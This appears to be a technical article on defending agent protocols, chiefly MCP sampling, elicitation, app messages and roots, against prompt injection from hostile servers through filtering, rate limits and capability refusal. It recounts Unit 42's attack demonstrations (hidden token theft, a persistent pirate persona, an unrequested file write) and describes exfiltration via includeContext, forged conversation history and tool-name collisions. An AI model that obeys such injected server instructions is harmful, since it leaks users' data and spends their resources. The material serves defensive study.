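# Filtering and Rate-Limiting Requests to the Model in Agent Protocols as a Defence Against Prompt Injection

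## How a server can send a request back to the model

An agent protocol is a standard for connecting a large language model to outside programs such as file readers, databases and web services. The model calls these programs, known as tools, to look things up or act for the user. Some protocols also let a program that provides tools, an app inside the conversation or another agent send the user's model a prompt to answer. Whoever writes that prompt can plant instructions in it. To defend against such prompt injection, developers can restrict these requests, chiefly by filtering their content and limiting how many get through.

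Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model takes as instructions. A model reads the user's question, a web page and a database record as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not need access to the conversation and can leave instructions in material that the model will read later. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with establishing this form.

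The main example of a protocol with requests in both directions is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026. It publishes the specification in dated revisions, and revision 2026-07-28 changed how requests to the model are sent, so a statement about MCP can be true of only some revisions.

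### The parties and one ordinary tool call

The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation and has access to the model. A *server* is a program that offers tools, data or prompts over the protocol, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet. For each server, the host runs a separate *client* that manages the connection. The model exchanges text only with the host, which acts on the model's output. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), which covers the 2026-07-28 revision, lists among its design principles that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should be unable to read it or see into other servers.

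Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York, an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) for the same revision. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` message and received the definition of a tool named `get_weather`, with a description and a schema for its one argument, a location. The host places that definition in the model's context along with the question. The model outputs a request to use `get_weather` for New York, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message, and the server returns a line of text saying it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds the line to the conversation and runs the model again to write the answer the user sees.

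The Model Context Protocol specification calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model picks the tool. The model ran twice, and the host put the prompt together both times. The server supplied a tool definition and a result.

### A sampling request, step by step

Sampling is the MCP feature by which a server asks the client's model to generate text. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains it with a tool named `summarize_file`. After reading the file, the server can ask the client's model to summarize it, whereas without sampling it would have to use its own algorithm. Sampling appeals to server developers because they don't have to run a model, get a key from a model provider or pay for the model's use.

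Under the 2026-07-28 revision the request travels like this:

1. The user asks for a summary, the model picks `summarize_file`, and the client sends `tools/call`. The message lists the client's capabilities, meaning the features it declares it supports. If sampling is missing from the list, the server may not ask for it.
2. The server reads the file and writes a prompt, say an instruction to summarise the document in three points, followed by the document.
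3. The server answers the call with an `InputRequiredResult` in place of a summary. This holds the prompt, in the form of a `sampling/createMessage` request. It may also hold an opaque string in which the server has saved its place.
4. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it. (The specification recommends this step and does not require it.) The host then runs the prompt on the model.
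5. The user may review the completion too. The client sends the original `tools/call` again under a new identifier, with the completion and the opaque string attached.
6. The server uses the completion to finish its work and returns the summary as an ordinary tool result, or it asks for further input.
7. The host adds the result to the main conversation, and the model answers the user.

The model has now run three times, and the server wrote the prompt for the second run. This pattern takes its name from Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. In each round, the server asks for input and the client retries the call with the answer. A single tool call can take several rounds.

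Earlier revisions had no retry. Instead, while handling a tool call, the server sent its own request to the client and waited for the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the Python SDK, describes this as the server calling back. The 2026-07-28 revision removed that channel and deprecated sampling, though sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

### What the message contains

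A request from the summarising tool could look like this under the 2026-07-28 revision:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "messages": [
      {
        "role": "user",
        "content": {
          "type": "text",
          "text": "Summarize this report in three points: [text of the file]"
        }
      }
    ],
    "systemPrompt": "You are a careful technical editor.",
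    "includeContext": "none",
    "modelPreferences": { "speedPriority": 0.8, "intelligencePriority": 0.4 },
    "maxTokens": 300
  }
}
```

An optional `tools` field is absent here. The client has a good deal of freedom with most of the fields, as Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) and the official reference for the C# kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class CreateMessageRequestParams*, set out:

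| Field | What the server puts in it | What the client may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt, as a list of messages with roles | Should let the user view, edit or refuse it |
| `systemPrompt` | Standing instructions for the model (optional) | May change or ignore it without notifying the server |
| `includeContext` | A wish for extra material from this server or from all servers | May change or ignore it without notifying the server |
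| `tools` | Tools the model may ask for during this request | Must return an error if it has not declared support |
| `modelPreferences` | Weights from 0 to 1 for cost, speed and intelligence, plus hints at model names | May ignore them and choose any model |
| `maxTokens` | The maximum length of the reply (compulsory) | Must respect it, but may generate less |

Every entry in `messages` has the role "user" or "assistant". The protocol has no role for the server, so a server's instructions normally arrive as "user" messages. The server can also write "assistant" messages. Because the list represents the whole conversation so far, the server can invent a history, including replies the model never gave.

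*Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), the proposal that added tools to sampling, called the `includeContext` field ambiguously defined and suggested that the difficulty of implementing it had helped keep clients from adopting sampling. The default is "none", and the 2026-07-28 revision deprecates the other two values, "thisServer" and "allServers". A client may disregard the field when following it would expose sensitive information to the server, but this freedom also means that a server cannot rely on "none". *Secret MCP* (2026), a system that writes design specifications from screenshots, requests "none" to keep each analysis separate from the others. Because the client can alter the request, it also calls for a fresh process and workspace wherever the separation has to hold.

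The 2025-11-25 revision added the `tools` field. Its entries are valid for one request only and need not match the tools the server offers publicly. If the model's output contains a call to one of them, the client passes that output back. The server, not the client, runs the tool and then sends a new sampling request with the result added. This can repeat for many rounds. According to the official Kotlin reference, Model Context Protocol's *CreateMessageRequestParams*, a client that has not declared support for tools in sampling must reject a request containing this field with an error.

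That reference also gives the purpose of `maxTokens`, which is to prevent runaway completions. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The server sets this limit, so it gives little protection against a hostile server, which can set it high. The client protects the user through its right to stop before the limit or refuse the whole request. In the 2026-07-28 revision, a server must not assume that the client will fulfil its request.

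### The difference from a poisoned tool result

Text from a server also reaches the model in ordinary tool use. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three sources of this text: the tool's description, the descriptions inside its argument schema, and the tool's response. All three enter the model's context verbatim, and the agent framework validates none of them. An attacker poisons the tool by hiding an instruction in one of them. But the host composes the prompt that contains the poisoned text. That prompt also contains the user's real question, and the host can mark the poisoned text as tool output.

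In a sampling request, the server writes the whole prompt and can pass its text off as the user's. Maloyan and Namiot analysed an early version of the specification, from December 2024. They point out that a server may use the "user" role and that hosts need not mark where the message came from, so the model receives the server's text in the same format as something the user typed. They found no visual indicator of the difference in any of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue). Their paper is unreliable on some details of the protocol. For example, it lists sampling among the capabilities that a server declares, when the client declares it. This doesn't affect the point about roles, which still holds in the 2026-07-28 revision.

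A server that uses sampling receives the model's completion, can do what it likes with it, and can adjust its next request accordingly. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page usually doesn't learn how the model responded, unless the instruction also gets the model to send data out. The user also pays for each of the server's attempts. Chafik described the aim of adding tools to sampling as letting servers run "their own agentic loops using the client's tokens", under the user's supervision. This is convenient for honest servers, but it also gives dishonest ones free computing.

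A sampling request can give a server less access than a poisoned tool result does. A poisoned result enters the main conversation, where the model can see the user's data and call the host's tools. A sampling prompt with `includeContext` set to "none" need contain only what the server wrote, and the host can run it without tools. How much this helps depends on how well the host separates the sampling request from the main conversation. Even then the separation is incomplete, because the server receives the completion and its final tool result enters the main conversation. The server can still poison that result, and it can use the sampled completion to help write it.

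This can happen even when the server's developer is honest. In the summarising example, the file's text sits in the same message as the server's instruction, under the role "user". If somebody has planted an instruction in the file, the server will deliver it to the model labelled as the user's.

### "Server-initiated" and "model-initiated"

The specification usually calls these requests "server-initiated", a term that has had two senses since July 2026. Up to the 2025-11-25 revision, the server opened the exchange, and the diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) begins with "Server initiates sampling". In the 2026-07-28 revision, a server can only return a request to the client inside a result, not send one directly, as the PHP kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Server-initiated requests*, explains. The official page on multi round-trip requests uses the term in both senses,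 stating that the protocol no longer supports server-initiated requests but defining the contents of the new result as a map of "server-initiated requests".

The two senses of "server-initiated" don't conflict, because one concerns who opens the exchange and the other concerns who writes the request. The client now opens every exchange, but the server still determines that the model should run and writes the prompt. For prompt injection, it matters who writes the request, so "server-initiated request" remains a fair name, under either revision, for any request a server makes of the client, whether for a model's output, a user's answer or a list of folders.

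The term "model-initiated" fits less well. In the architecture diagram for 2026-07-28, "User- or model-initiated action" refers to the ordinary case in which the host's own model picks a tool. The term suits a request *to* the model only when another model, or another run of the same one, drives the server or remote agent that sends it. Chafik's loops come close, because the model's output selects a tool, the server runs it, and the result shapes the next prompt. A remote agent with its own model is a closer match, because that model writes the prompt. If an attacker has injected instructions into that model, the agent can send hostile requests even when its owner is honest.

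### Who the attacker is

Unit 42's analysis of sampling assumes that the host, client and model work correctly and that the server is untrusted. The server may have been malicious when it was installed, or an attacker may have compromised it later, for instance through a software dependency. The threat model excludes bugs such as buffer overflows, attacks on the client's infrastructure, and the tricks attackers use to get people to install a malicious server. Maloyan and Namiot similarly assume an attacker who controls one server among several, or plants text in sources that a server retrieves, but cannot alter the model or the host's code. In both cases the attacker does not control the model but can still deceive it, and the attacks depend on that deception.

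A hostile server is a plausible threat. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% instruct the reader to download and run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

Because the server is untrusted, the host and its clients have to provide the defence, which they can do in five ways. They can refuse requests by type, for instance by never declaring the sampling capability. They can run a content filter, a rule or classifier that inspects each request or reply and passes, edits or blocks it. They can cap the number of requests served in a given time (a rate limit), the tokens each request may use and the rounds a single call may take. They can hold a request or its reply until a person approves it. They can also log each server's requests and the replies it received, so that an operator can trace an attack afterwards.

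## What a hostile server can do with a request to the model

Unit 42 has published the most detailed account of attacks through sampling. Its researchers wrote a hostile server and connected it to a coding copilot, an AI assistant inside a code editor. They did not name the copilot because other products that support sampling could have the same weakness.

The researchers built the server on Anthropic's "everything" server, a demonstration program that exercises all the features of MCP, and gave it a working code-summarising tool called `code_summarizer`. When the user asked for a summary of a source file, the copilot's model picked the tool, which then sent a sampling request with a summarising prompt. They added a different hidden instruction to this prompt in each of three demonstrations.

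### Three demonstrations on a coding copilot

In the first demonstration, the hidden instruction made the model write a fictional story of about 1,000 words as well as the summary. The user paid for the story but never saw it, because the copilot condenses a tool's output before displaying it and left the story out. The user could have found it only by expanding the server's raw console output. Unit 42 acknowledges that the concealment depended on this copilot's design, and that another host might show the full reply or warn about hidden content.

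A more careful server wouldn't need that help. The client gives the completion to the server, which writes the tool result, so the server could cut the story and return only the summary. The user could then detect the extra output only by reading the completion before the client released it, or by noticing the added cost on the bill.

The second demonstration showed that an injected instruction can persist. The hidden instruction made the model include another instruction in its reply, and that reply became part of the main conversation. From then on, the copilot followed the new instruction, a harmless one to talk like a pirate. When the user asked for improvements to the code and told the copilot not to use any tools, it gave eight suggestions in pirate speak, without any involvement from the hostile server. According to Unit 42, the compromise affects the entire session, and a more sophisticated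 instruction could make the assistant dangerous.

The server could have done this without sampling by writing the same instruction into its tool result, as any poisoned tool does. But the demonstration shows that a completion can carry an injection out of the sampled run. A host that trusts completions because its own model wrote them would let this completion through and have to catch the instruction later, in the tool result.

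In the third demonstration, the user asked only for a summary, but the model also called a tool named `writeFile` to save its response to a file in a local folder. The reply mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where a reader would easily miss it.

This result is weaker than it looks because the hostile server also supplied `writeFile`. If the server's own code could write to the user's disk, it didn't need the model to do so. The attack would matter more if the tool belonged to a different server, such as the widely used filesystem server, because a hostile server on the internet with no access to the user's disk could then reach it through the model. This would work only if the host let the model call other servers' tools without asking the user, either during a sampled run or in the main conversation afterwards. Unit 42 mentions this variant but doesn't demonstrate it.

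All three demonstrations show that an attack can work, but none measures how often it succeeds. Unit 42 tested only one copilot and does not report which model the copilot used or how many attempts were made.

### How often the attacks succeed

Maloyan and Namiot measured frequency using 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two benchmarks for prompt injection against agents. The other 137 were new attacks on MCP itself, either through sampling or from one server to another. They ran the scenarios against four servers, for files, Git repositories, a SQLite database and Slack, and against a fifth that they wrote to be adversarial. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the models by direct function calls, without MCP.

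Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Over MCP it was 52.8% overall. Injection through sampling had the highest rate of the four kinds of attack, at 67.2%. The results by model were as follows:

| Sampling attacks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Exfiltration | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
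| Persistence | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

Exfiltration means that the server got sensitive material out of the model's context. Persistence means that the attack survived into later sessions, whereas Unit 42's pirate persona lasted for only one. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how the attack carried over. A model has no memory of its own between sessions, so the host must have stored something, perhaps in a file or a memory feature. Without knowing what the host stored, a reader can't tell which other hosts would have the same problem.

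These high rates aren't surprising, because the server writes the whole prompt in the "user" role and developers train models to follow such prompts. The failed attacks may be more informative, since they suggest that the models sometimes refused a request because of its content, even though it seemed to come from the user.

### How far to trust the figures

The study has several problems, some of them serious. The simplest is that its percentages are out of date. All three models came out in 2024, few people still use models from that generation, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist prompt injection.

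In their abstract, Maloyan and Namiot state that MCP's design amplifies attack success by 23 to 41% compared with direct function calls, but their table gives increases of 16.6 percentage points for indirect injection, 23.7 for manipulated tool responses and 41.6 for attacks that spread between servers. The abstract's range seems to leave out the smallest increase, and it presents percentage points as percentages. The relative increases are much larger, at about 53%, 83% and 211%. There is no comparison figure for sampling, because a tool connected by direct function calls has no equivalent feature, so the 67.2% figure can't support a claim that MCP makes sampling attacks more successful.

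The totals are hard to reconcile too. Elsewhere in the paper, the success rate over MCP is 51.2% for InjecAgent and 38.7% for AgentDojo. If those rates cover the 312 and 398 adapted scenarios, the other 137 would have to succeed about 97% of the time for the average over all 847 to be 52.8%, but the paper gives 67.2% for sampling and 61.3% for attacks between servers. The tables may count different runs or weight them differently, but Maloyan and Namiot don't explain the discrepancy.

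The paper also does not report how many of the 137 scenarios used sampling. If each scenario ran once per model, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama is at most one scenario. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is larger, but it would still be only about nine scenarios if half of the 137 used sampling, so the ranking of the models deserves little weight.

*MCP Clients*, a community reference on modelcontextprotocol.info, shows from the published schemas that sampling has been a client capability in every revision since the first, dated 2024-11-05. Maloyan and Namiot confuse which side declares sampling, and they build one of their three vulnerabilities on that mistake, in which a server that at first claims only to offer data can later start sending sampling requests. Servers don't declare sampling, so the server has no claim to exceed. The risk depends on whether the client has declared sampling and,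 if it hasn't, whether it rejects the requests. The same reference lists five dated revisions, none of which matches the "v1.0" of December 2024 that the paper names as its subject.

The paper's survey of three hosts has a similar weakness. It found that none of them showed where a sampling message came from. That would be worrying if the versions examined (Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9) had supported sampling, but Cursor 0.44 didn't support MCP at all. MCP support arrived in the updates to version 0.45, according to Cursor's *0.45.x · Changelog*. In a later post on Cursor's user forum, *MCP Sampling Support*, a user still asks for sampling and complains that GitHub Copilot in VS Code already has it.

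It is less clear whether Claude Desktop and Continue supported sampling. In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list, *Example Clients*, showed no sampling support for either of them or for Cursor. An early edition credited Claude Desktop and Continue with full support for all MCP features, though its longer entry for Claude Desktop mentioned only resources, prompts, tools and local servers. Neither edition covers the exact versions in the study. A host without sampling support has no sampling requests to label, so the survey is poor evidence that hosts hide where these messages come from.

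A more interesting doubt concerns the "user" role itself. Maloyan and Namiot blame the attacks on the fact that a server's text looks the same to the model as the user's. This is plausible, but they never changed the role alone to see what difference it made. (The defence they tested, which tags each request with its origin, adds several other changes at the same time.)

Injected text isn't always more persuasive when it appears in the user's input. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the data that a server provides and tested them on different hosts. Claude Desktop passed the data to the model as a text file, and the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in every trial. A host built with the open-source framework fast-agent put the same data directly into the user's input, where the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in only 13.3%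 of trials but against GPT-4o in every trial. The effect may depend a good deal on the model, though the hosts also differed in other ways and the attacks didn't use sampling.

The study supports only the modest finding that attacks through sampling succeeded more often than not with 2024 models and a client that passed a server's prompts to the model. Maloyan and Namiot do not mention a person approving the sampling requests, so their success rates probably describe a host with no safeguards of its own.

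### Newer models and real attacks

No one appears to have published measurements of attacks through sampling on models from 2026. The closest recent work is an October 2026 benchmark in *COPEX*, for which Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran 25 types of attack on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept everything except the model the same and found an average attack success rate of 64.4% over 3,375 trials. None of the 25 types is a sampling attack, so this rate can't be used as an estimate for sampling attacks.

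The benchmark is still useful for judging whether newer models remain vulnerable. Attacks that planted instructions in files succeeded in 0% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93.3% on Gemini 3.1, and 100% on GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Attacks that put malicious content in tool responses succeeded in 20% of trials on both Claude models, 46.7% on GPT-5.5, and 100% on Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded, but the differences are too large to be noise. Sampling attacks might well fail against some current models and succeed almost every time against others, so a host that lets its users choose the model has to plan for the most vulnerable one.

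Zhao and colleagues come closer to sampling but give no separate figure for it. In one of their examples, a tool that claims to generate poems instead has the user's model draft advertisements for the attacker's product. A server's data resources can also make sampling requests. They describe the same kind of abuse through elicitation, where the server asks the user a question without involving the model. In their example, a restaurant-booking tool announces a lottery for a free meal and asks for a government ID number to claim the prize.

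They built a test server for each of twelve categories of attack. Attacks in a tool's own code, the category that includes sampling abuse, succeeded in every trial on every combination of host and model. They attribute this to the hosts' failure to check whether a server does what it advertises, which lets hidden code run unnoticed. The 100% is therefore a success rate for hidden code, not for sampling abuse.

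There also seems to be no public report of an attack through sampling outside a laboratory, probably in part because few clients have ever supported the feature. VS Code (2025) called sampling "perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability" when it announced support in June 2025, but other vendors were slow to follow. In October 2026, modelcontextprotocol.info checked the documentation of Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code, Zed and Gemini CLI, and found sampling only in VS Code's. It also connected a test server to Claude Code, which declared support for elicitation and folder lists but not sampling. Some smaller clients offer sampling, including the open-source agents goose and fast-agent.

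Attackers also have easier options. Someone who gets a user to install a hostile server locally can already run code on that user's machine, and may gain little by going through a model. It isn't hard to install one by accident. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers and ran two open-source scanners on them. mcp-scan flagged four. AI-Infra-Guard caught seven of the ten servers with malicious tool code, but each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

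The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that the danger has been small so far, and much weaker evidence that the attacks don't work. A theft like the one in Unit 42's first demonstration would also be hard to notice, so it could go unreported.

### Harms that need one request and harms that need many

Unit 42 contrasts "one-time token theft" with an injection that compromises the whole session, which is a difference in how long the harm lasts. The number of requests an attack needs is more useful for choosing a defence, because a content filter checks what each request contains, while a cap only limits how many requests the server can make. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm grows with the number of requests, so the sorting below is inferred from how the attacks work.

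| Harm | Requests needed | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that stays in the conversation | One | Content filter |
| A tool call the user didn't ask for | One | Content filter |
| Theft of data that is already in the prompt | One | Content filter |
| Extra output at the user's expense | One for a trivial sum, many for a large bill | Caps on tokens and requests |
| Running the attacker's own workload | Many | Caps on tokens and requests |
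| Trying different prompts until one works | Many | Both |

Unit 42's second and third demonstrations belong in the first two rows. Each used one hidden instruction in one summarising request, and a rate limit loose enough for a legitimate summariser to work would have allowed that request. A server can also steal data with a single request if the host has put something sensitive into the sampled prompt, because the completion goes straight to the server.

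Stealing computing power is different, because one theft is worth very little. In Birhan and colleagues' benchmark, a complete agent run of up to ten turns on hosted models cost between about 0.7 and 5.7 cents at May 2026 prices. As a rough guide, a server would need between 1,700 and 14,000 such runs to take $100 worth of computing, and a cap would stop it early. A content filter would help much less, because the poem tool's request for an advertisement contains no suspicious instruction, and an honest marketing tool might send exactly the same prompt. The theft shows only in the volume of requests or in the mismatch between a request and what the tool is supposed to do.

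The number of requests also matters when the server is looking for a prompt that works, because it sees every completion and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 58.3% success rate that Maloyan and Namiot measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt is already more likely than not to succeed, and the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 93%. Any cap that leaves the feature usable therefore still allows enough attempts for one to be likely to succeed.

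If an injection succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, because the model is newer or sits behind a good filter, a server with 100 attempts would still succeed about 63% of the time, but one limited to five would succeed only about 5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so a server that adapts its prompt after each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one that repeats the same failed prompt will do worse. Even so, a cap probably adds little protection when attempts often succeed, but a good deal when most of them already fail.

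## Which types of request can be restricted

A host does not need to filter or rate-limit a type of request that it never accepts. It can easily give up some types, because servers can do the same work another way. Refusing others breaks the task, because they handle a sign-in or contain the answer the user asked for.

### How a client refuses a whole type

In MCP, the client refuses a type by leaving it out of its list of capabilities. Up to the 2025-11-25 revision, the client sent this list once, in a handshake that opened the connection. The 2026-07-28 revision removed the handshake, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) the client now attaches the list to every request it makes. A client that accepted every kind of sampling, elicitation and folder request would attach this:

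```json
{
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
    "sampling": { "tools": {}, "context": {} },
    "elicitation": { "form": {}, "url": {} },
    "roots": {}
  }
}
```

A host can refuse sampling requests that include tools by deleting `"tools": {}`, or refuse all sampling requests by deleting the whole `sampling` entry. Because the capability list is now sent with each request, the host could also declare sampling only when it calls a tool that needs it, such as `summarize_file`.

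The server may not ask for anything the client hasn't declared support for. If the server can't finish the job without such a request, it returns error -32021, according to *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK.

A hostile server can ignore this rule, so the client has to enforce it too. The official TypeScript SDK enforces it on both sides, according to Model Context Protocol's *Handle requests from the server*. A developer who writes a client without such an SDK has to add the check. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the client can refuse simply by abandoning the call, because the server isn't waiting for a reply. One result can contain several requests, and the client shouldn't answer only the ones it accepts. Model Context Protocol advises servers to ask again for whatever is missing, so a partly answered call can get stuck in a loop.

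The same list can declare extensions, including the one for embedded apps. Claude Code's channels and remote agents have controls of their own.

### Sampling in plain text

In plain sampling, the model reads the server's prompt, and the server receives the completion, the reason the model stopped and the model's name.

The model's name is easy to overlook, but a hostile server that knows it can choose a prompt to suit that model. Birhan and colleagues found that models differ in the attacks they resist. The client fills in the name field and can use a vague value, such as "host-model" in the Model Context Protocol guide's sample code.

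A ban on plain sampling disables tools whose servers have no model of their own. As a replacement for sampling, the Model Context Protocol project recommends that servers call a model provider directly, at the developer's expense. The protocol could drop sampling as early as its first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the project's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

This replacement stops servers from using computing power at the user's expense and from sending their prompts to the user's model. It protects less against poisoned documents, because an instruction planted in a file can still distort the summary, which enters the main conversation as a tool result. A developer who doesn't want to pay for a model may also rewrite the tool to return the whole file and leave the host's model to summarise it. The planted instruction then enters the main conversation word for word,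 where it can do more harm than in an isolated sampling request. A ban could therefore increase the risk of prompt injection when an honest server handles untrusted documents.

A less restrictive option is to declare only basic `sampling`, approve it separately for each server, and run each prompt without the host's tools or the conversation history.

### Sampling with conversation context

The `includeContext` field makes sampling riskier, because its widest value, "allServers", asks the host to add material from every connected server to the prompt.

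Suppose a user has connected an email server and a hostile weather server. The weather server sends a sampling request for "allServers" context, with a prompt that tells the model to repeat any passwords it can see. If the host complies, the user's emails go into the prompt and the completion goes to the weather server. The theft takes one request and no tool call, and it violates the design principle that a server should not be able to read other servers' data.

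Refusing this does very little harm. A completion may be less informed without the extra material, but a server that needs a particular fact can receive it as an argument to its tool.

The client should still expect servers to set `includeContext` to "thisServer" or "allServers", although the project has discouraged both values since the 2025-11-25 revision. In the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, servers "should not" use them unless the client has declared `sampling.context`, which is a weaker rule than the "must not" for tools in sampling. The client therefore has to treat the field as "none" itself, whatever the server sends.

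### Sampling with tools

A server that adds tools to a sampling request also adds more free text, because the model reads each tool's name and description. The server gets back the model's choice of tool and arguments. It can also set `toolChoice` to "required", which forces the model to call at least one tool before it finishes. This probably makes it harder for the model to refuse a suspicious request in plain words.

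Like `writeFile` in Unit 42's demonstration, these tools normally let the server do only what it could have done without the model. The danger is greater if the host runs the wrong tool by mistake. A hostile server can give one of its tools the same name as a tool that belongs to the host or to another server, and a host that looks up the name in its own list might run that other tool with the user's permissions.

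Using tools also increases the number of requests. In the Model Context Protocol example, a question about the weather in Paris and London takes two sampling requests, and the user must approve four things: the original prompt, the tool calls, the follow-up prompt and the final answer. A longer task would need many more.

The client can refuse tools and keep plain sampling by declaring `sampling` without `tools`. Servers that run long agent loops then lose a feature they depend on, but they can use a clumsier workaround. A server can ask the model in plain text for a tool's name and arguments, run the tool, and put the result in its next prompt. Refusing tools in sampling therefore removes forced tool calls and the risk of confused names, but the loop can continue until a cap stops it.

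### Elicitation

An elicitation request goes to the user. In form mode, the server sends a message and a simple form, and gets back whatever the user enters. In URL mode, the server asks the client to open a web page, and gets back only the user's consent to visit it. What the user types there goes to the website without passing through the client or the model.

Normally, none of the server's text reaches the model until the tool result arrives. But according to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, a client that is itself an agent might answer an elicitation automatically. The server's question then becomes a prompt, and the model may fill in the form with details from the conversation. A host that refuses sampling but lets its agent answer forms gives the server another way to reach the model and the user's data.

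Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), for the 2026-07-28 revision, forbids servers from using forms to request secrets that grant access or authorise transactions, such as passwords, API keys and payment details. It allows them to request names and email addresses. The government ID number in Zhao and colleagues' lottery example does not fit clearly into either category. A hostile server would ignore the rule, so users rely on the client for protection. The client must show which server is asking and let the user decline.

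A complete ban on elicitation would break sign-ins to other services, payments and any tool that needs more information from the user partway through a call. It could also weaken security, because URL mode is meant to keep secrets out of the client and the model. Without it, a legitimate server has no permitted way to collect an API key during a call, so the user would have to set up the key beforehand.

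A milder choice is to refuse only one mode of elicitation. An empty `elicitation` entry declares support for form mode only, so the client can inspect each answer before sending it, for instance to catch a card number. A client that accepts URL mode must show the user the full address, must not fetch the page in advance, and may open it only after the user agrees. These rules help the user spot a misleading link, but the user still can't tell from them whether the page's owner is honest.

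The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that connects agents to clients such as code editors, bases its elicitation feature on MCP's 2026-07-28 text.

### Folder lists

Roots are the folders that the client marks as relevant to the user's work. The request for them is the safest for the model because it contains no free text. In Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), the whole request is the method name `roots/list`, and the reply is a list of file addresses with optional display names.

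The reply can still reveal private details, because a path often includes the user's name and may include a folder named after a customer or an unannounced product. The client can reduce this risk by asking the user before it replies and listing only the folder the task needs.

A host loses little by refusing a server's request for roots, the list of folders the server is meant to work in. The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates roots, and the project recommends passing folders as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration. But refusing the request does not restrict which folders the server can read. Roots are defined in the protocol as guidance, not access control, so a local server that can read the user's disk can still do so without the list.

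### Messages from an embedded app

The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a small web page, such as a chart or a booking form, for the host to display inside the conversation. Salomon, Yosef and Chafik (2025) proposed it in *MCP Apps* as an optional feature that client and server have to agree on. The host runs the page in a sandbox so that the page can't access the host's cookies or storage.

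The page's text can still reach the model from inside the sandbox. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* lists two ways for an app to send it. With `ui/message`, the app adds a message to the conversation, and the model normally responds. With `ui/update-model-context`, the app supplies material for the model to read later. According to Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest*, each update replaces the last one and triggers no response, and the host usually holds it until the next message.

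An app message puts text written by the server's page into the main conversation, where the host's tools are available. In this respect it is riskier than an isolated sampling request. However, the app gets less back. The result in Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiMessageResult* has an error flag but no dedicated field for the model's answer, although the server may learn more if the model then calls one of the server's tools.

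An instruction in a context update can affect the model when the next message arrives, even though nothing happens straight away. That message can come from the user or from the app itself through `ui/message`, so an app with both features can add an instruction to the context and then start the model without waiting for the user.

The host can prevent this combination. In Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiHostCapabilities*, `message` and `updateModelContext` are separate options, so a host can accept context updates but not messages, and then only the user can start the model. The host can also refuse the whole extension without losing much, since tools still return text to hosts that don't display apps.

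Reports on OpenAI's developer forum give some idea of what honest apps lose. *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)* describes a carousel of clickable cards built for ChatGPT. ChatGPT accepted the app's context updates but then dropped them, so the developer put all the context into a message instead. This worked until the web version of ChatGPT, which had hidden such messages from the transcript, began to show them in full. Users then saw a large block of text that they hadn't written. The phone apps still hid these messages.

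Although the developer reported the visible text as a fault, showing it improves the defence against prompt injection, because a user can't object to an instruction that the host hides. A reply in *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*, a thread about the same change, suggests keeping the visible message short and letting the model fetch the rest by a reference number. That would tidy the transcript but hide most of the text from the user again.

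Another developer reports in *ui/message from MCP App posts visible user message* that the app's message appears in ChatGPT but doesn't trigger the tool call that the same words trigger when the user types them. This restriction was accidental, but it might be worth adopting as a rule. A host could let the model answer an app in words without running tools. All three threads describe individual developers' experiences, and the behaviour they report may have been temporary.

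### Events pushed into a running session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called channels that lets an MCP server push events into an open session. Anthropic offers channels as a research preview for Telegram, Discord and iMessage, and developers can build others for alerts from their own systems. Channels are Anthropic's addition and not part of MCP. Claude Code's newer client runtime does not register a channel whose server uses the 2026-07-28 revision of MCP.

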